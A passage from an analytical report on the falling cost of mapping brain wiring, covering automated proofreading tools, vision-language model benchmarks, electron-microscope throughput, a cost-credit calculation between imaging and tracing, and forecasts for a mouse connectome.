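That figure counts only the successful joins. To find them by hand, people would probably have had to check many of the other 800,000 fragments too, and checking the full million would have taken about 20 person-years. The project would never have paid for that. Proofreaders needed 44 person-years to complete about 40% of the connections, or roughly one person-year per percentage point, and the loose fragments would have taken at least three times as much work per point. Automation therefore made the map a little more complete than people would have made it, but didn't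 reduce the hours they worked.

### Steering along axons and searching for bad branches

RoboEM, which Helmstaedter's group published in 2024, automates the flight mode the group had earlier built for people. A convolutional network uses the images ahead to steer along the inside of a neurite and avoid the membranes. It can start where a segmentation breaks off and continue to the next piece, the task Motta and colleagues had given to students. Huang and colleagues credit it with improving segmentations of mammalian tissue, while Autoproof similarly improved those of the fly.

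NEURD works on merge errors instead. It converts the three-dimensional surface of a neuron into a graph of branches, each labelled with properties such as thickness and direction. It then applies rules written by neuroscientists to find branches that do not fit, such as an axon that makes an implausible turn. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* presents the program as a source of measurements as well as corrections, because the same graph can be used to compare the shapes of neurons.

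NEURD's 164,000 edits to the MICrONS map would have taken about 1.8 person-years by hand at FlyWire's pace, or 6.6 at the MICrONS pace. NEURD's rules are easy to inspect, but they only work on neurons with a cell body. *ConnectomeBench* tested NEURD on its own set of merge errors, but only 14 cases met this requirement, and NEURD identified none of them correctly. The sample is too small to say much about accuracy, but it shows that the method cannot help with the many axon pieces in a block that have no cell body.

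### Testing general-purpose models

A language model that can interpret images might proofread without special training. To test this, Jeff Brown and colleagues at MIT built *ConnectomeBench* from the edit histories of FlyWire and MICrONS. They showed each model three views of a reconstructed shape, without the electron microscope images. One task was to determine whether two pieces belonged together, and another was to determine whether a piece contained a merge error. The table compares the best language model in each task with a small image network trained for that task and with students who had proofreading experience; guessing would score 50%.

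| Accuracy (%) | Fly, splits | Mouse, splits | Fly, merges | Mouse, merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 75.4 | 78.6 | 62.8 | 61.5 |
| Trained image network | 72.0 | 66.7 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| People | 84.0 | 90.2 | 74.0 | 80.0 |

OpenAI's o4-mini did best among the language models in all four columns. It improved on split errors after the researchers read its explanations and wrote instructions to correct its mistakes. For example, it had treated a large gap between two pieces as a sign that they were separate neurons, when the gap was often a missing section.

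The human scores limit what the test can show. People disagreed with the recorded edits in 10% to 26% of cases, partly because they saw only three still pictures. They also answered only about 50 questions per task, so differences of a few points mean little.

*ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) expanded the test to 716,485 decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. A single network trained on both shapes and microscope images matched human accuracy on split and merge errors.

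The negative examples for such a test must be chosen carefully, because a network can otherwise learn to reject anything unusual. According to the documentation for *ConnectomeBench2*, the team paired real corrections with three kinds of control: a wrong piece next to the right one, two different neurons that meet at a synapse, and a real branch point that could be mistaken for a merge. An earlier release had about 224,000 real edits and 178,000 controls. The team also divided the tissue into cubes 50 micrometres wide and assigned each cube to either training or testing, so that the network could not score well by memorising neighbouring spots.

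Vision-language models are about as accurate as the dataset's own network when trained on the same data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma 4 12B on the full dataset. It scored 95.0% on splits and 90.9% on merges, compared with 94.2% and 91.1% for the dataset's own network when it used only microscope images. Before fine-tuning, Gemma did no better than chance. On a smaller test set, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 57% and 73% with no examples and at most 76% with four.

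### Tissue from unseen species

A mouse project could start sooner if a network trained on existing maps worked on new tissue. Li and colleagues trained models only on proofreading decisions from mouse and fly maps, then tested them on human and zebrafish tissue. Each figure below is the best result from three models of the same type.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | Splits, vision-language | Splits, specialist | Merges, vision-language | Merges, specialist |
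|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 93.3 | 94.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 |
| Fly | 86.6 | 90.1 | 80.1 | 79.7 |
| Human (unseen) | 83.1 | 85.4 | 77.3 | 66.9 |
| Zebrafish (unseen) | 88.0 | 89.3 | 82.7 | 74.7 |

Specialist networks and vision-language models both handled split errors in the new species about as well as in the fly. On human merge errors, the specialist networks lost much more accuracy than the vision-language models, which may have done better because they had already been trained on a huge range of other images. This evidence is weak because the full dataset's test portion has only 60 merge decisions for human tissue and 54 for zebrafish, so a few cases could change the result.

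Brown and colleagues found that they could predict where their network would fail by measuring how much new data differed from its training data. Within familiar tissue, the network's confidence was also a good guide to how often it was right. A project could therefore accept confident answers automatically and have people review the rest. Where the tissue looks unfamiliar, people could label a small sample first.

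Software that scores high on a balanced test may still need human supervision to correct a map of a brain. If a network checked a million branch points, of which 1% were merge errors, and was right 91% of the time on both good and bad ones, it would find 9,100 of the 10,000 errors but also flag 89,100 correct branches. Cutting at every flagged point would do more harm than good. If people reviewed only the flagged points, however, they would have about 90% fewer to inspect.

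None of these benchmarks measured proofreading time, so their accuracy figures cannot be converted directly into person-years. The test sites were also either places where people had already found an error or controls chosen to resemble those places. On a new map, software would first have to find the sites, and after detecting a merge it would have to work out where to cut.

### Labels that make neurons easier to tell apart

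These methods all work from images in which every neuron looks much the same. Another approach gives neurons different chemical labels, called barcodes, before imaging. *Feasibility of 3D Reconstruction of Neural Morphology Using Expansion Microscopy*, a 2017 study, describes how software could use barcodes to decide which fragments to join. The software rejects any join that would put two barcodes in one object and merges pieces that share a barcode, even if they do not touch.

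E11 Bio's version, PRISM, uses 18 proteins as labels. Researchers inject a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of the proteins. Every infected neuron takes up a random selection of the viruses and fills with the corresponding proteins out to the ends of its branches. They then embed the tissue in a gel, swell it to five times its width, and photograph it with a light microscope in seven rounds of staining. Where two axons touch, the mixture of proteins changes from one axon to the other, even if the boundary is too faint to see.

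Eighteen proteins allow 2¹⁸ − 1, or 262,143, combinations, but each protein appeared in only about 20% of cells, and most neurons had between three and six. If the proteins were independent, two neurons would match on any one protein with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and on all 18 with probability 0.68¹⁸, or about one in 1,000. A loose end with 100 other labelled fragments nearby would have a 9% chance of at least one false match, so the software compares barcodes only within a limited distance.

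In *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus and compared it with automatic tracing of equivalent single-colour images. Using barcodes to find the boundaries let the software follow a neuron four times as far before making an error. Using them again to join broken pieces raised the total gain to eightfold. The joins also crossed gaps in the tissue, where methods that depend on continuous images usually fail.

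The eightfold gain applies only to neurons that carried the labels, and the baseline was a single-colour light-microscope image rather than an electron microscope image, so it cannot be compared with PATHFINDER's tenfold drop in errors. The gain is in distance, and the team did not report how many hours of proofreading it would save. The automatic joining also adds a few merge errors because some neurons share a barcode.

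*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* describes LICONN, which also expands the tissue but does not give each neuron a barcode. It stains the tissue densely enough for flood-filling networks to trace the neurons. Researchers can also mark particular molecules in the same sample to help identify synapses, but the software still has to separate neighbouring axons by their boundaries. Laboratories without electron microscopes could use LICONN to produce suitable images, and Huang and colleagues expect that Autoproof could help correct the results.

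In the PRISM pilot, the barcode labels corrected many errors without human help, but this only partly supports E11 Bio's 2024 promotion of PRISM as the first "self-proofreading" platform. The team estimated that the brain it used contained about 100,000 different barcodes. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so if every neuron were labelled, about 700 cells on average would share each barcode. Payne and colleagues suggest combining barcodes with methods that assess a neuron's overall shape, such as PATHFINDER. Shape could rule out many false barcode matches, and barcodes could resolve joins where both shapes look plausible, but the size of any combined gain is unknown.

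## Microscopes, algorithms and people: dividing the credit

Zanichelli and colleagues credit faster electron microscopes and AI-driven reconstruction for cutting the cost per neuron from $16,500 to about $100. The post announcing their survey, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, also credits automated tissue handling. How much each contributed depends on what imaging and tracing cost before and after the improvements.

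### Faster microscopes

A scanning electron microscope moves a narrow beam across the tissue and measures one pixel at a time. A transmission electron microscope sends a broad beam through a thin section and photographs a whole field at once.

Scanning with a single beam is too slow for large volumes. *Challenges of microtome‐based serial block‐face scanning electron microscopy in neuroscience* calculates that one microscope would take more than 18 years to image a cubic millimetre, even with fairly coarse voxels of 10 by 10 by 30 nanometres. That is a rate of about 600,000 voxels per second.

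Conventional transmission microscopes spend most of their time moving the sample. They expose each field for about a second, then take four seconds to move to the next. Davi Bock's group, which took the images that FlyWire later used, cut the exposure to four frames of 35 milliseconds and the move to 30 to 50 milliseconds. About four-fifths of the time saved per field came from moving the sample faster. With four cameras side by side, the microscope recorded 50 million pixels per second, 40 times the conventional rate, according to *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*. The time spent changing samples lowered the average to 27 million.

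At that average rate, one microscope could have photographed the fly brain in 50 days. It took 16 months, with two of these microscopes and a third with one camera and a robot to load samples. Most of that time must have gone on other work, probably including handling the roughly 2,400 small metal grids that carried the sections.

For MICrONS, the Allen Institute put the sections on a long tape instead. *A petascale automated imaging pipeline for mapping neuronal circuits* (Yin, Brittain and colleagues, 2020) describes microscopes that hold 5,500 sections at a time and find each one by its barcode. The software checks focus and overlap during imaging and flags bad sections. The team had to image about 10% of the sections again, which was possible because imaging had not destroyed them. Each microscope averaged 100 million pixels per second and cost about $250,000, half for a second-hand instrument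 from the 1980s and half for the modifications.

*Fast imaging of millimeter-scale areas with beam deflection transmission electron microscopy* (Zheng, Own and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design that moves the sample less often. The microscope bends the electron beam to nine neighbouring fields in turn before moving the stage. Stage movement takes only 4% of the time spent on a section, and the microscope averages 300 million pixels per second. The whole system costs less than $500,000.

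Scanning microscopes became faster by using many beams at once. The 61-beam machine that imaged H01 cost about $4 million. Zheng and colleagues cite an effective rate of 190 million pixels per second for such a machine, but imaging H01's 1.4 petabytes took 326 days, which works out to only 50 million. *How innovations in methodology offer new prospects for volume electron microscopy* (Kievits, Lane and colleagues, 2022) mentions a 331-beam version that was not yet on sale.

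The table spreads each microscope's purchase price over five years of use. It leaves out staff, maintenance and sample preparation.

| Microscope | Map | Million pixels per second | Imaging time | Microscope-years per mm³ | Purchase cost per mm³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-beam, block face | – | 0.6 | – | 18 | – |
| Ion beam | Hemibrain, male fly | 0.7 | 13 months on seven (male fly) | 100 | – |
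| Camera array | FlyWire | 27 | 16 months on three | 1.8 at full speed | – |
| Tape-fed | MICrONS | 100 | 6 months on five | 2.5 | $125,000 |
| 61-beam scanning | H01 | 190 | 326 days on one | 0.9 | $710,000 |
| Beam-deflecting | None of the major maps | 300 | 37 days on four (estimate) | 0.4 | $40,000 |

Collins and colleagues calculate that $100 million worth of beam-deflecting microscopes could image a mouse brain in 0.69 years, compared with 3.75 years for the tape-fed design and 17.5 for the 61-beam one. The 0.69-year estimate is for microscopes that run continuously. If they ran 65% of the time, as Zheng and colleagues assume for the estimate in the table, imaging would take about a year.

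At these speeds, the microscope is no longer the main expense. The tape costs $4 to $8 per section, and a cubic millimetre yields about 22,000 sections when cut 45 nanometres thick. The tape for that volume therefore costs $90,000 to $180,000, at least twice that volume's share of the microscope's price.

### Ion beams and expanded tissue

Ion-beam microscopes are far slower, but their voxels are as fine in depth as across. Xu, Hayworth and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced FIB-SEM systems for large-volume 3D imaging*, made these microscopes about ten times as fast by collecting more of the scattered electrons, and reliable enough to run for months. The ion beam destroys each surface after imaging, so a bad restart can leave a permanent gap. In one 100-day run, the system stopped more than 20 times for planned maintenance and several more for breakdowns, but only one interruption left a visible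 flaw.

Xu and colleagues estimated that one microscope would take about 100 years to image a cubic millimetre at 8 nanometres per voxel. The male fly project later ran at almost exactly this speed. At that rate, the hemibrain's 26 trillion voxels would have taken its two microscopes about eight months.

Mouse tissue is easier to image than fly tissue because it takes up more stain and its neurites are thicker. Xu and colleagues thought 16-nanometre voxels would be enough to trace it, which would reduce the imaging time for a cubic millimetre to eight years. Kenneth Hayworth, one of the developers, told the Simons Foundation (2021) that a mouse brain might in some ways be simpler to image than a fly's.

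Expansion microscopy has no measured speed to compare with these. Once the tissue has swollen, light microscopes can photograph large areas of it quickly. Collins and colleagues estimated the method's potential by combining a 24-fold expansion method from one study with fast light-sheet microscopes from others, but no laboratory had yet combined them in a high-throughput system. An expanded brain would also need cutting, which could lose some tissue.

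### Machine learning during imaging

Some of the gain in imaging speed now comes from machine learning. SmartEM, a system from Harvard, MIT, Johns Hopkins and the manufacturer Thermo Fisher, adds a neural network to an ordinary single-beam microscope. Meirovitch, Chandok and colleagues (2025), in *SmartEM*, call the approach machine learning-guided electron microscopy. It works as follows:

1. The microscope scans an area quickly, which gives a noisy image.
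2. A second computer runs a neural network on the image and marks the places that need more detail.
3. The microscope scans only those places again, slowly, and combines the two scans.

The average time per pixel is

time = fast scan + (share rescanned × slow scan).

Suppose a fast scan takes 100 nanoseconds per pixel, a slow one takes 1,000, and the network selects 10% of the area to rescan slowly. The average is 200 nanoseconds per pixel, five times as fast as scanning everything slowly. But the microscope also has to move the stage and focus, and it may have to wait for the network. If these steps add 100 nanoseconds per pixel to both methods, the speedup falls to 3.7 times. Earlier work had concentrated on reducing beam time, so *Analysis of smart imaging runtime* considers the whole process.

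One of SmartEM's developers told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that it can make a single-beam microscope run ten times as fast. The microscope would still be much slower than a tape-fed transmission microscope, but many laboratories already own a single-beam machine.

Neural networks also align the images, as they did for FlyWire. Zheng and colleagues describe alignment quality as a major limit on segmentation accuracy.

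For a time, microscopes produced images faster than software could process them. Meirovitch, Matveev and colleagues reported in *A Multi-Pass Approach to Large-Scale Connectomics* (2016) that a multi-beam microscope produced a terabyte about every two hours, while the fastest segmentation software needed 140 hours on 500 processor cores to process one. That system would have needed 32 years to process the two petabytes of images from a cubic millimetre of brain tissue. Faster microscopes alone would have produced more images than anyone could use.

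### Old and new methods compared

A simple formula for the cost of a map is

total cost = imaging + tracing.

To compare old and new methods, the calculation below assumes that a year of microscope time costs $200,000, including the operator and upkeep, and that a person-year of tracing or proofreading costs $50,000. The microscope figure is a guess. At $50,000 per person-year, proofreading a mouse brain would cost $15 billion, which is near the middle of Wellcome's range.

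The old microscope is a conventional transmission instrument, at 1.25 million pixels per second. The new one for the fly is Bock's camera array.

| Input | Fly | Plausible range | Mouse | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old imaging (microscope-years) | 3 | 3 to 7 | 20,000 | 9,000 to 30,000 |
| New imaging | 0.14 microscope-years | 0.14 to 4 | $300 million | $40 million to $1 billion |
| Hand tracing (person-years) | 850 | 500 to 2,000 | 4 million | 0.7 to 4.7 million |
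| Proofreading (person-years) | 33 | 33 to 90 | 300,000 | 100,000 to 1 million |

For the fly, the high figures for imaging allow for the 16 months the work actually took, and the high figure for proofreading adds engineering, training data and cell typing. For the mouse, the hand-tracing figure assumes 3,000 kilometres of axon and four passes in flight mode. E11 Bio's version of the Wellcome plan is the source for both the $300 million for new imaging and the $800 million for alignment and segmentation, which is counted here as part of automated tracing.

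These inputs give the following costs, in millions of dollars:

| | Hand tracing | Automated tracing with proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Fly, old microscope | 43.1 | 2.25 |
| Fly, new microscope | 42.5 | 1.68 |
| Mouse, old microscope | 204,000 | 19,800 |
| Mouse, new microscope | 200,300 | 16,100 |

The cost of the fly map falls 26-fold and that of the mouse map 13-fold. The mouse total of $16 billion is higher than the $10 billion estimate that Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* attributes to Wellcome, but well within the range of published estimates.

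### Why the order matters

The new microscope saves the same number of dollars no matter when a project adopts it, but the speedup is a ratio, so it depends on what the rest of the project costs at the time.

If a fly project buys the new microscope while people still trace by hand, the total cost falls from $43.1 million to $42.5 million, or about 1%. If the project automates tracing first, the same microscope cuts the total from $2.25 million to $1.68 million, or 25%. In the mouse, the new microscope saves 2% if it comes before automated tracing and 19% if it comes after.

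Automated tracing also gets more credit if it is counted after the new microscope. In the fly, it cuts costs 19-fold with the old microscope and 25-fold with the new one.

A fair division averages the two orders. Since reductions multiply, their logarithms add, so the microscope's share is

share = ½ × [ln(*A*/*B*) + ln(*C*/*D*)] / ln(*A*/*D*),

where *A* is the cost with both old methods, *B* with only the microscope new, *C* with only the tracing new, and *D* with both new. For the fly this gives

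½ × (0.013 + 0.292) / 3.24 = 0.047.

The microscope therefore gets about 5% of the credit, and tracing gets 95%. The mouse figures give 4% and 96%.

Changing the fly's inputs one at a time within their ranges, or lowering the cost of a person-year to $20,000, keeps the microscope's share below 10%. The mouse result depends more on the assumptions:

| Assumption for the mouse | Total reduction | Microscope's share |
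|---|---|---|
| As in the table of costs | 13-fold | 4% |
| Hand tracing in one pass (1 million person-years) | 3-fold | 11% |
| Proofreading takes 1 million person-years | 4-fold | 3% |
| Proofreading takes 100,000 person-years | 33-fold | 7% |
| Proofreading takes 20,000 person-years | 97-fold | 11% |
| A person-year costs $20,000 | 12-fold | 9% |
| Old imaging costs $10 billion | 13-fold | 10% |

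The 20,000 person-years in the fifth row are close to the low estimate for correcting PATHFINDER's errors at FlyWire's pace. As proofreading becomes cheaper, imaging makes up more of the remaining cost, so a faster microscope matters more.

Microscopes get more of the credit if the savings are measured in calendar time rather than money. A single conventional microscope could have imaged the fly brain in three years of continuous running, so the project could have managed without a faster one. Imaging a mouse brain would take 1,000 conventional microscopes 20 years. Participants in the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Brain Connectivity Workshop Series* (2021) estimated that it would take 5 to 10 years with the technology of the time. They also thought that nobody yet had a reliable way to divide a whole brain into manageable blocks without losing tissue, a problem that faster imaging would not solve.

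### A check against fast hand tracing

In the mouse, the gain from automated tracing is less certain than a share of 96% suggests. Tracing 3,000 kilometres of axon once at flight mode's 1.5 millimetres per hour would take 2 billion hours, or 1 million person-years. Wellcome's 2023 estimate for proofreading the automatic reconstruction is about 100,000 person-years, only a tenfold reduction. The higher figures attributed to the same plan, 300,000 to 1 million person-years, would make the reduction threefold at most.

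One pass by hand would leave many mistakes, so this comparison understates the savings from automation. With four passes, hand tracing would take 4 million person-years, and automation would cut the labor by a factor of 4 to 40. The calculation also leaves out work that software already does with little help. At the rates for cortex, tracing the dendrites of a whole mouse brain by hand in one pass would take another 120,000 person-years, and marking the synapses at five seconds each would take 180,000.

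The methods of 2023 sped up the mapping of mouse axons by much less than the 1,500-fold that some accounts give for the fly. A large speedup in the mouse depends on later systems such as PATHFINDER.

### How much of the tracing gain came from machine learning

Sebastian Seung, one of FlyWire's leaders, said that advances in AI made the fly map possible and that nobody could have reconstructed it by hand, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. Other evidence supports giving machine learning most of the credit. Collins and colleagues report that RoboEM's developers put its computing cost at 1/400 of what people would charge for equally accurate tracing. RoboEM also repaired split errors 3.5 times as well as flood-filling networks did.

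But the 95% share for tracing in the fly includes more than machine learning. The comparison on fixed images gives a 26-fold reduction in labour, and the 2019 segmentation alone made tracing 5.4 to 11.6 times as fast. In logarithms, that is 52% to 75% of the tracing gain. The credit for the fly then divides roughly as follows:

- 49% to 72% for the 2019 segmentation
- 24% to 46% for later improvements in segmentation and alignment, the editing system, and the organisation of the work
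- 5% for the microscope

Machine learning also accounts for some of the middle item, since neural networks did FlyWire's segmentation and alignment, so its total share is at least half and could be as high as 90%. Nobody has tested FlyWire's editing system with the older segmentation, or the newer segmentation with older tools, so the range can't be narrowed from the available data.

Published estimates of the speedup from machine learning often include gains that came from elsewhere. *Advanced Technologies for Local Neural Circuits in the Cerebral Cortex* cites a tenfold speedup from automated segmentation for a block of mouse cortex with the same dimensions as Motta and colleagues' block. In their block, automation probably contributed only about a factor of two.

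*Crowdsourcing the creation of image segmentation algorithms for connectomics* describes a reconstruction of about 1,000 neurons in the mouse retina, which took 20,000 hours. It says the work would have taken 10 to 100 times as long without automation. That may be right compared with outlining every neurite by hand, but tracing only each neurite's skeleton, or center line, had already made the work 50 times faster without machine learning.

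Seung's claim that hand tracing was impossible also needs qualifying. FlyWire's 287 researchers could have completed 850 person-years of work in about three years if all of them had traced full-time. At $50,000 per person-year, this would have cost $42 million, or $80 million to $100 million with the synapses included. Zimmer (2025) describes MICrONS as a $100 million effort, so a government could have afforded to map a fly brain by hand. Machine learning let a group of laboratories map one without such a budget. The claim is much stronger for the mouse, where hand tracing would cost $200 billion.

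### What better images contribute

The cost formula treats imaging and tracing as separate, although worse images lead to more errors for people to correct. Xu and colleagues reported that, in the fly's visual system, reconstruction from ion-beam images with 10-nanometre voxels was three to five times as fast as an earlier reconstruction from 40-nanometre sections. It also yielded 50% more synaptic connections in the same kind of circuit.

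Thin sections help most when a neurite runs parallel to the cut. In 40-nanometre sections, a thin neurite lying flat may appear in only one or two images, and its membranes blur into the tissue above and below. The problem is worse in the fly because its neurites are typically only about 0.2 micrometres wide, according to *En bloc preparation of Drosophila brains enables high-throughput FIB-SEM connectomics*.

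Finer pixels within each section help less. When Meirovitch, Matveev and colleagues reduced the pixel width from 6 to 3 nanometres, the error score of their segmentation fell by 8%. A modified network did slightly better, with only 17% more computation than the 6-nanometre version.

A project can therefore improve accuracy through slower imaging or more human proofreading. Xu and colleagues spent 10 days imaging a cube of fly brain 8 micrometres wide at 4 nanometres per voxel. Imaging it at 8 nanometres would have taken about two hours, but they expected that scan to need hundreds of hours of proofreading. The slower scan may be worthwhile for a cube this size, but imaging a whole brain 120 times as slowly would not be feasible without many more microscopes.

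The formula can include this effect. Suppose automatic segmentation of old images of the mouse brain needed four times as much proofreading, while hand tracing took the same time as before. The cost with old images and new tracing would rise from $19.8 billion to $64.8 billion, and the microscope's share of the credit would rise from 4% to 28%. In the extreme case, where automation saves nothing unless the images are new, neither improvement saves much by itself and the shares are almost exactly equal.

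FlyWire is good evidence that better imaging doesn't explain the whole speedup. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* says that the hemibrain's images, which had few defects and voxels equally fine in all directions, significantly sped up its reconstruction. But FlyWire used 40-nanometre sections with many defects and still needed slightly less labour per neuron than the male fly project, which had ion-beam images. By 2024, better software had made up for much of the difference in image quality in the fly.

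The credit is harder to divide for cortex, because PATHFINDER was tested on better images than those of MICrONS. Nobody can say how much of PATHFINDER's advantage comes from its algorithm until someone runs it on MICrONS-quality images.

Better algorithms also allow faster imaging. Zheng and colleagues imaged the same piece of hippocampus with exposures of 120 and 40 milliseconds. The shorter exposure cut the imaging time for a section of one square millimetre from 13.9 minutes to 8.8. It gave noisier images, but the segmentations looked similar. The comparison covered small blocks and relied on visual inspection, so it could have missed a modest increase in errors.

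Over the decade, the labor needed for tracing fell sharply relative to imaging time. In 2017, Xu and colleagues expected a fly brain to take five microscope-years to image and 100 to 1,000 times as many person-years to trace and proofread. That implies 500 to 5,000 person-years, the same range that Schlegel and colleagues gave that year. The male fly project used 7.6 microscope-years and 44 person-years, or about six person-years per microscope-year. It left most twigs unattached, so part of the fall reflects a lower standard of completeness.

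### Tools, wages and funding

Better tools for people have contributed as much as some generations of algorithms. The mouse calculation uses flight mode as its old method, so its 13-fold reduction excludes flight mode's ninefold gain over the skeleton tracing of 2011. If the calculation started from the tools of 2011, flight mode's better display would account for 46% of the total gain in tracing.

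Paying less for labour can cut costs as much as an algorithm can. Outsourcing the work at $10 an hour instead of $50 reduces its labour cost fivefold, which is about the low estimate for the gain from the 2019 segmentation, but it doesn't reduce the hours needed.

Volunteers and shared editing mainly affected how long the work took and who could take part. Professionals did most of FlyWire's proofreading, so unpaid work cannot explain much of the low cost. But a shared map let laboratories build on one another's corrections instead of tracing the same neurons separately. The 26-fold figure excludes this benefit because it compares the labour of making one map, with no repeated work in either case.

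Funding is harder to include because it paid for both the microscopes and the algorithms, which might have come much later without it. The shares therefore describe which improvements reduced the cost of a map. They can't be used to estimate what another $100 million would have achieved if spent on microscopes, programmers or proofreaders.

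## What the trend implies for a mouse connectome and for emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping one neuron at about $16,500 for the worm and about $100 for the larval zebrafish. A short summary of their survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), extrapolates this decline to about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost $70 million, and mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion, based on the survey's figure of 86 billion neurons.

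### A curve with few points

To match the projected price, the cost would have to fall much faster than it has so far. From 1986 to 2025 it fell 165-fold, or by half about every five years. At that pace it would reach $1 around 2060. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months, so the projection depends on new methods working as well as their developers hope.

The trend is based on little data. The curve uses best estimates for three projects, on the worm, the fly and the zebrafish, and experts' guesses about current costs. The zebrafish figure is also provisional, because people were still proofreading the map when the survey came out. Max Schons, who led the survey, writes in Asimov Press that one project to record and map the same zebrafish had cost more than $10 million since 2019. That is already about $100 for each of the animal's roughly 100,000 neurons. The sum includes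 recordings of brain activity, which a map alone would not need, but the remaining proofreading will add to it.

The three animals also have very different neurons. Schons gives about $100 per neuron for small animals such as flies, but about $1,000 for proofreading alone in rodents. The rodent figure matches 40 hours of proofreading per cortical axon at $25 an hour. Measured from the worm to the mouse, the cost per neuron has therefore fallen about 16-fold in four decades.

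Length explains much of the difference. A fly neuron has about 1 millimetre of neurite, while a mouse neuron may average as much as 57 millimetres. At $100 per fly neuron and $1 per mouse neuron, the cost per millimetre would have fallen by a factor of up to 5,700.

The maps also differ in completeness. White's group tried to record every synapse in the worm, but FlyWire links only 42% of its detected synapses to two traced neurons. Part of the fall in price came from later projects choosing to leave out some of the work. The curve is good evidence that mapping has become much cheaper, but it can't be used to predict when a mouse connectome will be finished.

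### Who expects a mouse map, and when

Besides Wellcome and E11 Bio, several groups have published targets for mapping a whole mouse brain. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne ask the US Congress to pay for brain maps of five small mammals. Zetta AI, a company that reconstructs neurons from microscope images, is aiming to map a whole mouse brain by 2034. The Foresight Institute's page *Dodam Ih* lists an April 2026 talk on the company's path to a mouse connectome.

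| Who | Target | Budget | Interest in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, 2023 | 2033 to 2038 | $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading alone | Funds research of this kind |
| Payne, for E11 Bio, 2024 | End of 2029 | A hundredth of the cost with 2023 methods | Develops protein barcodes and was seeking partners |
| Marblestone and Payne | First mouse two years after funding begins | $150 million for five brains | Payne leads E11 Bio, and Marblestone co-founded its parent organisation |
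| Asimov Press, 2026 | About five years | $100 million | Schons runs a consultancy in the field |
| Zetta AI, 2026 | 2034 | – | Would do part of the work |

The targets published after Wellcome's have earlier dates and lower costs, partly because they rely on methods that did not exist in 2023. Their sponsors also benefit from optimism, since funders are more likely to support a map that seems achievable soon.

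E11 Bio's date depends on the volume it images growing tenfold every year. The PRISM pilot covered 0.01 cubic millimetres, so five tenfold increases would reach 1,000 cubic millimetres, twice the volume of a mouse brain. On that schedule, the group would reach one cubic millimetre by the end of 2026 and 100 by the end of 2028. The number of distinguishable barcodes would have to grow at the same rate. Several years of tenfold growth are possible for a new method, but one bad year would push the target into the 2030s.

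The $100 million figure is uncertain. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and subsequent ones tens of millions, assuming that software does nearly all the proofreading.

Marblestone and Payne expect the price to fall to about $30 million per brain. At $50,000 per person-year, that would pay for only 600 person-years of proofreading, even if nothing were spent on other work. Wellcome estimates that proofreading with 2023 methods would take about 100,000 person-years, and an 84-fold reduction would still leave 1,190. To reach the lower price, barcodes would therefore have to remove more of the work than PATHFINDER's developers expect from their own system. Marblestone and Payne also estimate that conventional proofreading would take only "hundreds of person years", a tiny fraction of Wellcome's figure,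 and do not explain the difference.

Thomas Macrina, who heads Zetta AI, is more cautious about present methods. In *AI for Whole Brain Circuit Mapping*, he writes that mapping the mouse brain is a 1,000-fold increase in scale and will need substantial improvements in both accuracy and cost.

### What is under way in late 2026

The largest public programme is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023. According to Asimov Press, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. NINDS, the NIH's neurological institute, lists 11 grants, some of them for electron microscopy pipelines for the mouse. One project at the Allen Institute is to map a 10-cubic-millimetre piece, which is ten times the volume mapped by MICrONS but 2% of the brain.

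Funding for this work has become less certain. Zimmer reported in April 2025 that Congress had cut the budget of the BRAIN Initiative, which the programme is part of, by 40% in one year and another 20% the next.

Britain funds a separate effort at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a plan to start with the first vertebrate connectomes and work up to the mouse. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (October 2026) describes a project led by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for FlyWire. Bock wants to make fast electron microscopy available across biology, so the project will add imaging capacity but does not aim to map a mouse brain.

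These grants pay for methods, equipment and work on pieces of the brain, and a map of the whole mouse brain would need much more money. In 2021, John Ngai, the director of the BRAIN Initiative, told the Simons Foundation that the technology would need at least five years before anyone could start building one. Five years later, research groups are still working on pieces, so his caution was justified. By contrast, Schlegel and colleagues' forecast for the fly was two years too optimistic.

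### Amdahl's law and the cost of a mouse brain

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes how much a whole job speeds up when only one part of it does. If that part makes up a share *p* of the total and becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

However large *s* becomes, the result can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*). The same formula works for costs.

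The calculation below for the mouse uses the costs in Payne's version of the Wellcome plan, with the middle of the range for proofreading. It adds $1 billion for storage, because Payne writes that keeping the raw images in the cloud would cost more than that. With these costs, *p* is 0.87. The last two columns reduce the cost of proofreading 84-fold, as PATHFINDER's developers hope, and then another tenfold.

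| Cost ($ million) | 2023 methods | Proofreading 84 times cheaper | Proofreading 840 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Alignment and segmentation | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Storage | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Proofreading | 14,000 | 167 | 17 |
| Total | 16,100 | 2,267 | 2,117 |

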